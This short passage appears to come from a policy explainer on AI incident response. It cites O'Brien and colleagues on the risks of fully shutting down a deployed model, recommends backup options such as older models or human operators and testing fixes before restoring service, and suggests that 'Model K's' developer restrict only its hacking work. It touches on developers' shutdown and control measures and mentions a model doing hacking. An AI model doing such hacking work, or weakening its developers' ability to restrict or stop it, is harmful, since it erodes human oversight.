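A full shutdown can do more damage. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause serious economic harm or even deaths, and that customers may move to a less careful competitor. They recommend that developers arrange substitutes in advance, such as an older model or human operators, and restore service only after testing the fix. Model K's developer could limit only the hacking work and keep ordinary coding help available.
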